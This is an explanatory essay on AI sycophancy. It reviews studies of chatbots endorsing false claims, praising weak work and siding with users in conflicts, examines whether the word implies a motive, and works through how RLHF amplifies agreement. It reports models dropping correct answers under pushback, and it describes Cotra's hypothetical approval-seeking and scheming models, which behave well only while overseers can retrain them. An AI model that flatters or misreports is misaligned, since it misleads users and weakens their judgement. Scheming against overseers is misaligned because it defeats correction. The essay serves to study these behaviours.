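# Describing agreeable AI behaviour without attributing motive, intention or social awareness to the model

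## What agreeable AI behaviour is, and what motive, intention and social awareness mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often agree with their users, praise them or take their side more than the evidence warrants. Researchers usually call this *sycophancy*, a word that in ordinary English means flattering powerful people for advantage. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that recent work has largely set aside the idea of a motive. Germani and Spitale (2026) still object to the word in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*. They argue that a sycophant is by definition a person who acts for gain, that language models have no motives, intentions or social consciousness, and that "complacency" would be a better name. Whether they are right depends on what chatbots do, how developers build them and what counts as a motive.

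### Three cases

In case A, a user asks a chatbot whether a person standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and it correctly answers no. When another user asks the same question but adds that he is fairly sure the answer is yes, the chatbot replies that he is right.

In case B, a woman pastes in a short story with flat characters and a predictable ending, and says she is proud of it. The reply describes the story as moving and original. When someone submits the same text without comment, the reply lists the story's weaknesses.

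In case C, a man promised a friend a place on a holiday trip, gave the place to someone else, and told the friend the day before departure. He asks whether he did anything wrong. The reply is that he was right to put his own needs first.

Researchers can check the reply in case A against a fact. Case B has no such fact, but they can compare the replies to one story with and without the author's remark. In case C, they usually compare the reply with what other people think of the man's conduct. Research has concentrated on the type that is easiest to check. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 cover open endorsement of a checkable error, 30 cover endorsement of an opinion or moral stance, and 12 cover unwarranted praise of the user's abilities or work. The same team surveyed 106 experts, and about 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the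 experts disagreed considerably about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports all three types in OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, using published tests. In the test for case A, a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer over several turns. The model's final accuracy was 59.6% by default and 81.9% when a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) told it to put accuracy before agreement. In the test for case B, the model gave feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work. Adding "I really like" made the feedback more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties, and adding "I wrote" did so in 79.5%, where a remark with no influence would give about 50%. Adding "I really dislike" made it more positive in only 2.2%, so the feedback followed the user's opinion in both directions. The test for case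 C used 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side, and the model cleared both narrators in about a quarter of them.

Tests of this kind apply pressure on purpose, so they are a poor guide to how common the behaviour is in daily use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives figures closer to daily use. An automatic classifier flagged excessive validation or praise in 9% of roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships, the nearest match to case C. It was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they did not. Anthropic was measuring its own product and used another Claude model as the grader.

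### What siding with the user does

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often models side with users and how this affects people. Their 2025 preprint of the same title provides many of the details.

The team tested 11 models between March and August 2025. Four were proprietary: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other seven, from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Newer models have since succeeded all of them. The prompts came in three sets:

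- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist;
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was at fault, all with the verdict that the author was in the wrong;
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

For the advice requests and the harmful statements, GPT-4o sorted the replies into those that explicitly endorsed the user's action, those that explicitly did not, those that endorsed it by implication, and those that were neutral. Human annotators could reliably reproduce only the split between explicit endorsement and explicit non-endorsement. The main measure therefore ignores the rest:

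action endorsement rate = explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit non-endorsements)

On the advice requests, the human answers scored 39% and the models averaged about 87%. The article gives the gap as "48%", which is a difference in percentage points; the models' rate is more than twice the human one. The measure leaves out implicit and neutral replies, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human answers. Across all replies, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases and the human advisers in 12%, while Qwen and the smaller Mistral model were roughly level with the humans. Most of the models did endorse users' actions more often than the humans did, but how much more depends on how one counts the replies that take no open stance.

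On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of the forum posts. The human figure is zero because the team picked only posts where readers had judged the poster to be at fault. Reddit readers may have their own norms, but the team got similar results with crowdworkers as judges. For the harmful statements, which had no human comparison, the average endorsement rate was 47%, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

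Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested the effects on people. The researchers had registered their analysis plans in advance. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the forum. In one dispute, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

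| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who received supportive replies with people who received critical ones. "Repair" means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. Yet people rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to the model.

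The main weakness is the lack of a neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than from support making them more certain. Cheng and colleagues report that they left out "neutral" replies because readers often took them for approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a later study, compares an affirming AI with an impartial one. Another weakness of the earlier study is that its outcomes are ratings and stated intentions, measured straight after the exchange. The effect also may not extend to every subject. When Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with more and less agreeable versions of one model, they found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions.

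None of this evidence depends on a claim about motive, and the numbers in the table would be the same whether or not GPT-4o has desires. The endorsement rates are counts of labelled text. In the live chat, the stance came from an instruction the researchers wrote. In the experiment that varied the stated source, participants became just as sure of themselves whether they believed a person or a machine had written the reply.

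### How developers make a chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and the details differ between companies. The first stage, pretraining, produces a language model, which is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the word that actually comes next receives a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including conversations in which people correct each other or politely agree.

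Developers then use the same procedure to train the model on example dialogues, in which a user asks something and an assistant gives a good answer. After this training, the model reliably follows a question with an assistant's reply, where previously it might have continued with more questions.

Developers next train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. People compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train the reward model, so that the preferred reply in each pair tends to get the higher score. The reward model has no independent access to the truth. If raters favour replies for being warm or agreeing with them, the scores reflect that preference as well as their preference for accuracy and clarity.

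In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. The combination is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some companies use a model for part of the grading. To reduce agreeable behaviour in relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude generate two replies to each invented scenario and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the replies followed the company's written principles.

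In case B, raters might see a frank review and a glowing one, and choose the glowing one slightly more often. The reward model would then give praise a slightly higher score, and reinforcement learning would make praise more probable when an author sounds proud. Training would have *selected for* praise, meaning that praise became more frequent because of its effect on raters. This can happen whether or not anything inside the model represents that effect or pursues it. The reward model takes no part in the later conversation. The author's delight may enter the training data of a future version, but it does not change the model that produced the reply.

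### Motive, intention, social awareness and felt experience

A *motive* is a desire or goal that explains why an agent acts. If an employee praises her manager's dull speech because she wants a promotion, her motive is the wish for promotion. But if she would have praised the speech anyway, out of habit, that wish is not her motive, even though she has it.

An *intention* is a commitment to act in a certain way to bring about a result. The employee may want the promotion for years without resolving to flatter anyone. Once she decides to praise Thursday's speech, she has an intention, which leads her to make sure she attends and to look for something in the speech that she can plausibly admire.

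*Social awareness* means representing other people as having attitudes, including attitudes towards oneself. The employee knows that her manager is vain and that he suspects her of disliking him. Germani and Spitale call this "social consciousness" and say that models lack it. Their phrase is easy to misread, because "consciousness" also suggests *felt experience*, such as being in pain or tasting coffee.

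None of the three concepts includes felt experience in its definition. A person in dreamless sleep still wants to finish her degree and intends to sit the exam in June, though she feels nothing at the time. Conversely, a newborn can presumably feel pain without having a plan or any view of what others think of it. Some philosophers hold that only a being capable of experience can have real desires, but that is a substantive theory that needs an argument, because it doesn't follow from the definitions. One can therefore ask whether a chatbot has motives without first deciding whether it feels anything.

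The three can also occur separately, as case B shows. Suppose several systems give the same praise to the same weak story. One has only learned a statistical link between the word "proud" and warm replies. It doesn't represent anyone's hopes or pursue any goal. Another represents internally that the writer hopes to hear that her story is good, and this representation changes its reply. It has a limited form of social awareness because it tracks one of her attitudes, though perhaps not any attitude she has towards the system. It need not want anything. A human interpreter is a partly similar case, since she may know exactly which compliment a diplomat hopes to hear, and say it, without wanting anything from him.

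Another system might have the goal of obtaining high scores but no representation of people, much as a chess program selects moves that lead to checkmate without representing its opponent's disappointment. If "goal" is read generously, this system has a motive but no social awareness. Intention would also require a commitment that guides later choices. In case C, a system might decide early to keep the man in the conversation and then choose each later reply to serve that end, dropping the flattery if criticism held his attention better. A single flattering reply is very weak evidence of such a commitment.

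*Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human traits or mental states to something that is not human, whether or not the attribution is mistaken. Germani and Spitale worry that repeated talk of "sycophantic models" will lead people to regard models as social actors with characters of their own. On the definitions above, such talk could be wrong about motive but right about social awareness, or the reverse, so a single verdict on "human-like" language is too coarse.

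### Reporting, predicting and explaining

One purpose of describing a model's behaviour is to report what happened. For case A, a good report might be that the model endorsed the false claim in 40 of 100 trials after a user had asserted it, and in none when the user had asked neutrally. Another researcher can check each part of that report. Ye and colleagues take this approach when they treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs and assume no intent, because most experiments cannot observe intent directly.

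"It wants to please" is a rather poor general rule for predicting how a model will respond to an untried prompt. The phrase might be useful even if it is literally false, provided that its predictions come true. But it suggests that a model which readily gives up correct answers will also be the most generous with praise. Naveed and Fain compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with a version instructed to agree at almost any cost. The instructed version kept only 8.7% accuracy under repeated pressure, against 59.6% for the ordinary one, yet its feedback responded to "I really like" slightly less often, in 90.4% of comparisons against 94.7%. Model rankings also depend on which behaviour is tested. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini is the most sycophantic model on a test of giving way to factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on a test of validation in personal advice. The phrase misleads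 because it treats several behaviours as one trait, and a label that implies no motive could mislead in the same way.

A motive would matter most in explaining why the behaviour occurs. At least three explanations fit the praise in case B. Proud authors may mostly receive kind replies in the pretraining text, and the model continues that pattern. Raters may have preferred praise, so reinforcement learning selected for it. Or the model may represent the author's hope and have the goal of pleasing her. These explanations can all be true together, and only the last gives the model a motive. A transcript of the conversation fits all three equally well.

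Deciding between possible explanations takes other evidence, such as what happens when researchers change the training data or intervene on the model's internal workings. This is hard even for developers. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 showed about half the previous version's rate of agreeable behaviour after Anthropic trained it on invented scenarios, but so much else had changed between versions that the company does not claim the scenarios were the cause. Anyone who explains a reply by citing a motive also claims that the model has a desire or goal and that this produced the reply. Someone can report the same reply without making that claim, or use the idea of a motive to predict replies without believing the model has one.

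## Whether the word "sycophancy" implies a motive

Germani and Spitale's case against the word "sycophancy" has six steps:

1. A sycophant is by definition someone who acts to gain an advantage.
2. Language models have no motives, intentions or social awareness.
3. So language models cannot be sycophants.
4. Training data, reward signals and design account for their agreeable behaviour.
5. "Complacency" names that behaviour without implying a motive.
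6. The choice of word matters, because "complacency" places agency in developers and institutions, while "sycophancy" places it in the model.

The conclusion that models cannot be sycophants follows from the definition and the claim that models have no motives. The other steps depend less on one another. Someone could accept that training accounts for the behaviour but still hold that training gives models motives, or agree that models cannot be sycophants but think the word harmless. Later sections therefore test the premises one at a time. Premise 1 is about what the word means, so the evidence for it comes from the word's history, dictionaries and the cases that people call sycophantic.

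### The word's history and its dictionary senses

The Greek *sykophántēs* joins the words for "fig" and "to show". According to the account that Germani and Spitale call the most widely accepted, the first sycophants informed on people who broke Athenian laws about the export of figs, often maliciously or falsely. The word then came to mean anyone who used the courts against others for personal gain, with no suggestion of flattery. In Latin and French its meaning shifted towards "hypocrite" or "deceiver". The sense of a person who flatters the powerful to get something from them became established only in modern English. Germani and Spitale argue that the word has described a person acting for a purpose throughout these changes. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, also hold that the historical concept assumes human agency and motivation.

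The word's history is weaker evidence of an implied motive than it looks. For more than two thousand years people used the word about other people, who generally act for purposes, so the sycophants on record would have had a purpose whether or not the word implied one. Similarly, "computer" usually meant a person who calculated for a living until about the middle of the twentieth century, and it is now the ordinary word for a machine. "Sycophant" has already lost its connection with figs, courts and false accusations, and it could lose the implication of purpose too.

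Current usage is a better guide. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, collected definitions of "sycophancy" and related words from five online dictionaries. The definitions differ in how firmly they tie the behaviour to a purpose:

| Dictionary | Word | Purpose in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Merriam-Webster | sycophant | "self-seeking"; praises the powerful "in order to gain their approval" |
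| Merriam-Webster | sycophancy | none ("obsequious flattery") |
| Collins | sycophantic | to gain an advantage for oneself |
| Cambridge | sycophancy | "usually" to get some advantage |
| Oxford Learner's | sycophancy | "especially" to get something |
| Dictionary.com | sycophancy | "self-seeking or servile" flattery |

Every dictionary includes a purpose somewhere, so Germani and Spitale are right that it belongs to the standard picture of a sycophant. But only two of the six definitions strictly require one, Merriam-Webster's for the person and Collins's for the adjective. The qualifiers "usually" and "especially" allow for sycophancy with no further purpose, and "self-seeking or servile" makes self-interest one of two alternatives. The only dictionary entry that Germani and Spitale cite for the word is Cambridge's, which includes the qualifier "usually".

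The Cambridge and Oxford definitions also require, without qualification, that the praise be insincere. An insincere speaker says something she does not believe, so even a sycophant with nothing to gain would need beliefs. Germani and Spitale could have based their argument on insincerity instead of advantage. Four of the five dictionaries also restrict the flattery to important or powerful people. Researchers dropped that restriction when they applied the word to chatbots, since most users are not powerful in the sense the lexicographers meant.

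### A courtier who flatters from habit

A courtier who grew up in a palace where everyone praised the king's verses might praise them himself without thinking about it. If his income is secure, he wants no favours, and he would carry on even after learning that the king never listened, then a wish for advantage doesn't explain his praise. Many English speakers would still call him a sycophant. The Dictionary.com definition fits him well, since his flattery is servile though not self-seeking.

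A defender of premise 1 might reply that the courtier's habit began with a motive, such as wanting an estate, and outlasted it, but we can change the example so that he never had one. Suppose that his tutors gave him sweets whenever he praised the king and scolded him whenever he was frank, before he was old enough to know what a favour was. The tutors had a purpose, but the boy had no plan then and has none now. His upbringing resembles the reinforcement learning of a chatbot that praises a weak short story. If he is a sycophant, premise 1 is too strict as a definition.

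In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes a person who aims only to please, whom translators usually call obsequious, from a flatterer, who does it for money or what money buys. He would call the habitual courtier obsequious rather than a flatterer. Modern English has words for both ideas, but "sycophancy" covers both, as Merriam-Webster's phrase "obsequious flattery" suggests.

Germani and Spitale claim both that a sycophant acts to gain an advantage and that the word applies only to a being capable of motives, whatever moves it on a given occasion. The courtier is a counterexample only to the first claim. He is capable of motives, since he has beliefs and wants, knows who the king is, and could start scheming tomorrow. He therefore does not show that a chatbot can be a sycophant, because Germani and Spitale's conclusion needs only the second claim. If models cannot have motives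 at all, they are not the kind of thing the word describes.

The claim about capacity is plausible for everyday English. If someone built a mechanical parrot that squawked "Well said!" after every speech, calling it a sycophant would be a joke that depended on everyone knowing the parrot wants nothing. Premise 2 concerns whether a chatbot is enough like the parrot.

### Human flattery and its counterpart in chatbots

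Researchers in communication and psychology have studied flattery for decades, mostly without using the word "sycophancy". *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and compares it with what chatbots do. It finds that research on people consistently describes flatterers as using praise as an instrument and having a slavish manner. Flattery in the narrow sense is open and excessive praise that gratifies someone's vanity and brings the flatterer a material or social benefit. It need not be false, because a flatterer can exaggerate something partly true or leave out the faults. Ingratiation also serves the speaker's interests, but it is subtler and often directed at someone higher in a hierarchy. An employee might agree conspicuously in a meeting, or offer one well-judged compliment.

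Chatbots fit this picture both in their output and in how people respond to it. They agree too much, validate without criticism and suppress dissent. Du and colleagues also cite experiments in which praise from a computer improved people's mood and raised their opinion of the computer, even when they recognised that the praise was insincere or inaccurate. Flattery can therefore affect the recipient even if the flatterer has no motive.

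Chatbots differ from human flatterers in circumstances and technique. Human flatterers work within a hierarchy, adjust to one person over months or years, and often have an audience. A chatbot has no rank, shows the same tendencies with every user, and usually has only one reader. Skilled human flatterers also steer conversations towards subjects that invite praise, or endorse an opinion before the other person has finished stating it. According to Du and colleagues, chatbots mostly agree with views the user has already revealed.

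Du and colleagues assert, but do not test, that chatbots lack intentionality and conscious goals. Their point about initiative is more useful, because other researchers could check it by counting instances in transcripts. A chatbot that only reacts is behaving as one would expect of a system without a plan. This is far from proof, though, because a system whose goal extended no further than its next reply would also only react.

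Du and colleagues accept most of the claims about people and machines in premises 1 and 2, but they keep the word "sycophancy". They define AI sycophancy as a tendency to validate, amplify or align with a user's assertions excessively or uncritically, and this definition involves no motive. But elsewhere in the article they write that sycophantic replies reflect a "relational alignment strategy", even though they deny that machines have strategies.

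Readers of a conversation can also see a motive in it whether or not there is one. The scale that Rehani and colleagues developed measures this impression. They began with 30 statements, which they derived from the dictionaries and from earlier research, and asked 877 people in three samples to read a conversation and rate one of the speakers. Eight statements survived. They form three factors, or groups of statements whose ratings tend to rise and fall together:

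- uncritical agreement: the speaker supported the other's viewpoint, and did not disagree or question assumptions;
- obsequiousness: the speaker flattered excessively, appeared eager to please, and "prioritized getting in A's good graces";
- excitement: the speaker was enthusiastic about the conversation and appeared excited to engage.

In the second and third samples, the speaker was a chatbot instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers rated the flattering version at 3.82 and 3.64 for obsequiousness, and the challenging version at 2.17 and 2.37. They treated obsequiousness and uncritical agreement as related but distinct, with a correlation of 0.61 in one sample and 0.49 in the other. People who saw more obsequiousness trusted the chatbot less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34, while the correlations between uncritical agreement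 and trust were close to zero.

In these readers' judgements, then, sycophancy includes an impression that the speaker is trying to win favour, distinct from its agreement. This supports Germani and Spitale's view of the word's ordinary meaning. The chatbot's flattery came from the researchers' own instruction, so the finding is not evidence about the chatbot's motives. Rehani and colleagues also removed their statements about sincerity because those statements produced unstable statistical results, so the scale leaves out the insincerity that two of the dictionary definitions require.

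### From a kind of motive to a pattern of output

When the word first came into wide use in AI research, it implied a motive. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company's wealth and power for themselves. The child can ask questions and set trial tasks, but all three types can give answers the child likes.

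Cotra argued that people who train powerful AI models may be in the child's position, because models with very different goals could all earn the human approval that training rewards. The sycophant models in her scheme "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval". In one of her examples, a financial adviser model earns approval by making its customers money, and so learns to invest their money in Ponzi schemes whose returns look excellent until the schemes collapse. A saint would avoid such schemes even when the customer would never find out in time. A schemer would seek approval only while people could still retrain it or switch it off.

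This argument depends on motive. The three types behave alike in training, so a definition based on that behaviour could not separate them. They differ in what they would do later, which Cotra predicts from their goals. She puts "motivations" in quotation marks at one point and notes the objection that advanced models might have no long-term goals, or might act largely out of habit, which would make the analogy too anthropomorphic.

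Cotra's sycophant also differs from the one in most dictionaries. Someone who flatters a king to obtain an estate wants the estate, and seeks the king's approval only to get it. Under Cotra's definitions he is a schemer, because her sycophant wants only approval. When Germani and Spitale write that models have "no concept of advantage", they therefore rule out the dictionary's flatterer but not Cotra's sycophant. To rule out hers, they need the broader claim in premise 2, that models have no motives of any kind.

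The second technical meaning arose when researchers began to measure the behaviour in existing models. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies of imaginary users and checked whether the answers moved towards the views that such a user would be likely to hold. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined five chatbots of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, on four tasks:

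- They compared feedback on a text with and without a remark about the user's opinion of it, as in case B.
- They asked factual questions and challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- They added a hesitant opinion to a question, such as a wrong answer the user thought might be right.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem and named the wrong poet.

The measurements are counts of what the models wrote. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. Models that could correctly name John Donne as the author of "Song" discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user attributed it to her.

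In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy as responses that match the user's beliefs instead of the truth. In the background section, they define it as a model seeking human approval "in unwanted ways", a definition they credit to Cotra and to Perez and colleagues. This second definition adds an explanation that the tests could not check. A model could repeat the name of the wrong poet because it continues from whatever the prompt supplies, and the test would not distinguish that from seeking approval. The results therefore support only the definition in the abstract.

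More recent definitions tend to leave out approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, use "sycophancy" to mean changing a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the reply moves towards it, and the reply loses accuracy or independent judgement as a result. Neither warmth nor agreement alone is enough. A system with no motives could meet all three conditions.

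Ye and colleagues, who also assume no intent, found that the newer work had replaced one uncertainty with another. Their taxonomy sorts the behaviours in the 70 papers they reviewed by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. The table shows how many papers covered each type, and some papers are counted more than once.

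| | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | Traits and abilities | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

An implicit response might continue from a user's false but checkable premise without correcting it or, when it responds to someone's emotions, leave out criticism that would hurt them.

The 106 experts then rated 24 descriptions of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). They gave the highest rating to abandoning a correct answer after the user objects. Whether the model was explicit or implicit made almost no difference for behaviours that concern the user's position (averages of 1.13 and 1.20), but it made a large difference for behaviours directed at the person. Explicit behaviours of that kind averaged 1.15, while implicit ones averaged 0.14, close to neutral. The average of all the experts'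 ratings was very reliable, at 0.96 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but the figure for a single expert was only 0.18, so any two experts may well disagree about a particular behaviour.

None of the 24 descriptions mentions a motive, yet the experts could still rate them all. About 89% also agreed that RLHF or similar training on preferences is the main cause, so most of them accept something close to premise 4 and still use the word. This is fairly good evidence that specialists can apply "sycophancy" to output alone. But the survey had no question about whether a sycophantic model needs a motive, and some experts may have assumed one. The team also started by recruiting people who had written papers using the term, and 47 of the 106 had written one of the papers in the review, so people who reject the word were less likely to be asked.

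### Whether a technical term can shed its old meaning

Premise 1 is thus roughly right about everyday English and Cotra's usage, but wrong about the definitions most researchers now test. Defenders of the word can say that technical terms normally develop this way, by dropping part of a word's everyday meaning. For example, computer scientists call an algorithm *greedy* if it takes the option that looks best at each step and never revisits the choice, and they don't mean that it has a motive.

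The comparison with "greedy" algorithms is less reassuring than it seems. "Greedy" has an exact definition, so programmers can settle any doubt about whether an algorithm is greedy by looking at its steps. The experts in Ye and colleagues' survey could not settle their disagreements that way. Also, no one takes "greedy" literally, because a routine for counting coins does nothing that resembles wanting. But when a chatbot writes warm sentences in the first person to someone who has just shown it her story, the literal reading of "sycophantic" is a serious possibility, and some researchers believe a version of it.

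In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned about programmers' habit of giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" because programmers who used them took for granted what their research was supposed to establish, and he thought the programmers themselves were the most likely to be fooled. He suggested calling the part something like G0034 and then seeing whether they could persuade anyone that it understood anything.

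The same substitution works on "sycophancy". Replacing the word with "G0034" in Yao and colleagues' definition loses nothing. G0034 is changing a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The findings of Sharma and colleagues about challenged answers and misattributed poems are also unaffected. But their statement that the model seeks human approval is no longer convincing, because without the familiar word a reader will want to know what shows that the model seeks anything. McDermott was worried about names that overstated a program's abilities, whereas "sycophancy" is an insult, but an insulting name can also lead readers to accept a claim without evidence.

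In *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988), Edsger Dijkstra advised programmers to say "error" instead of "bug". He thought "bug" was dishonest because it suggests that something crept into the program while the programmer was not looking, when in fact the programmer put it there. No programmer takes "bug" literally, but Dijkstra still thought it shifted the blame. If he was right, showing that researchers no longer mean a motive by "sycophancy" would not answer premise 6, which is about where the word directs attention. But Dijkstra gave no evidence that programmers who say "error" take more responsibility, and the claim about "sycophancy" needs evidence of its own.

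"Sycophancy" has also probably lost less of its original meaning than "bug" did. Some legislation defines it without reference to motive. A California bill, SB 1119, defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour by its likely effect on the user's autonomy and choices, and Ye and colleagues found similar wording in two other state bills. Explanations for the general public, however, still suggest a motive. In the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's online glossary entry *Sycophancy*, an AI system flatters or agrees with a user "to gain approval". The same entry notes that researchers borrowed the word from human flattery, and it attributes the behaviour to training that rewards user satisfaction. The Scottish Sensory Centre's *BSL AI Glossary*, for users of British Sign Language, describes a model as adjusting its answers to "what it believes the user wants to hear" and then explains this by patterns in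 the training data.

A charitable reader could take such phrases as shorthand. Engineers speak of heat-seeking missiles without crediting them with desires, and "approval-seeking" might mean only that training selected for replies that people approve of. Ye and colleagues presumably mean something like this when they describe the current research usage as an "approval-seeking behavioral pattern" in the same passage where they set motives aside. But a newcomer who consults a glossary cannot tell which reading is intended. These few entries show that the old meaning is still used alongside the new one, but they are not a survey of public explanations and do not show what readers take from them.

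The clearest case is Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a guide to harms for policymakers, developers and researchers. It describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". Cotra used those words for a hypothetical kind of future model that she distinguished from others by its goal, but Georgetown Law applies them to today's chatbots. Whether a model is sycophantic in Yao and colleagues' sense depends only on its answers, whereas Georgetown Law's description, read literally, is true only if the chatbot has a goal.

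## How training makes a model agree too readily

Premise 4 attributes agreeable behaviour to training data, reward signals and design, none of which requires the model to have a goal. Researchers often give a narrower explanation, that RLHF makes a chatbot more agreeable because raters slightly prefer agreeable replies. The mathematics of this explanation is well understood, but recent measurements suggest that much of the agreement in some models comes from training before RLHF.

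### From raters to rewards

Developers commonly train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which links people's choices between two replies to the difference between the replies' scores:

share of raters who prefer reply 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap))

Here the gap is the score of reply 1 minus the score of reply 2. If raters split evenly, the best-fitting gap is 0. If 55% choose the agreeing reply, it is about 0.2, and if 73% do, it is about 1.

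In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities (as summarised in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). Sharma and colleagues also found that both people and the models trained on people's choices often preferred a well-written agreeable reply.

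Raters can favour agreement without liking flattery. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters choose the reply that feels more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. Others may share the user's mistake. In case A, a rater who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon would choose the false reply because she thinks it is accurate. If shared mistakes explain much of the lean towards agreement, it should be strongest when people rate replies to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and have not tested it.

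### From rewards to replies

In the reinforcement learning stage, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × departure from the starting model

The departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new model's replies. Developers penalise this departure because training on reward alone can produce strange text that scores well. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β allows training to change the model a great deal.

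At the best solution, reward − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) has the same value for every possible reply. If it were higher for one reply than for another, moving a little probability to the higher one would increase the total. Rearranging gives the standard result:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

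Suppose the model in case A has only two possible replies, agreeing and correcting. The starting model agrees 30% of the time, the agreeing reply scores 1, the correcting reply scores 0, and β is 0.5. The agreeing reply then has a weight of 0.3 × exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 2.22, and the correcting reply has a weight of 0.7. The new probability of agreement is 2.22 ÷ (2.22 + 0.7), or about 76%. The table repeats the calculation for other values. All the numbers are illustrative.

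| Raters who prefer agreement | Reward gap | β | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 0.5 | 30% | 76% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 30% | 39% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30% | 76% |
| 45% | −0.2 | 0.5 | 30% | 22% |

A weak preference among raters can therefore have a strong effect if the penalty is also weak. If raters favour agreement by 55 to 45, the odds are 1.22 to 1. With the penalty weight β at 0.5, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by the square of that ratio, about 1.5. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power, about 7.4.

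The result also depends on how often the starting model agreed. If it agreed only 1% of the time, a gap of 1 with β at 0.5 would bring agreement to about 7%, and if it never agreed, no reward could change that. The formula contains old probabilities, scores and a penalty, with no term for a wish to please.

### When training amplifies agreement

A real chatbot has countless possible replies, and some agreeing replies score better than others. Shapira and colleagues showed that, in this more general case, training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(reward ÷ β) is higher among the agreeing replies than among the correcting ones. The averages are taken over all the replies that the starting model might give to a user with a false belief. Their paper uses β for the inverse quantity, so 0.5 here is 2 there.

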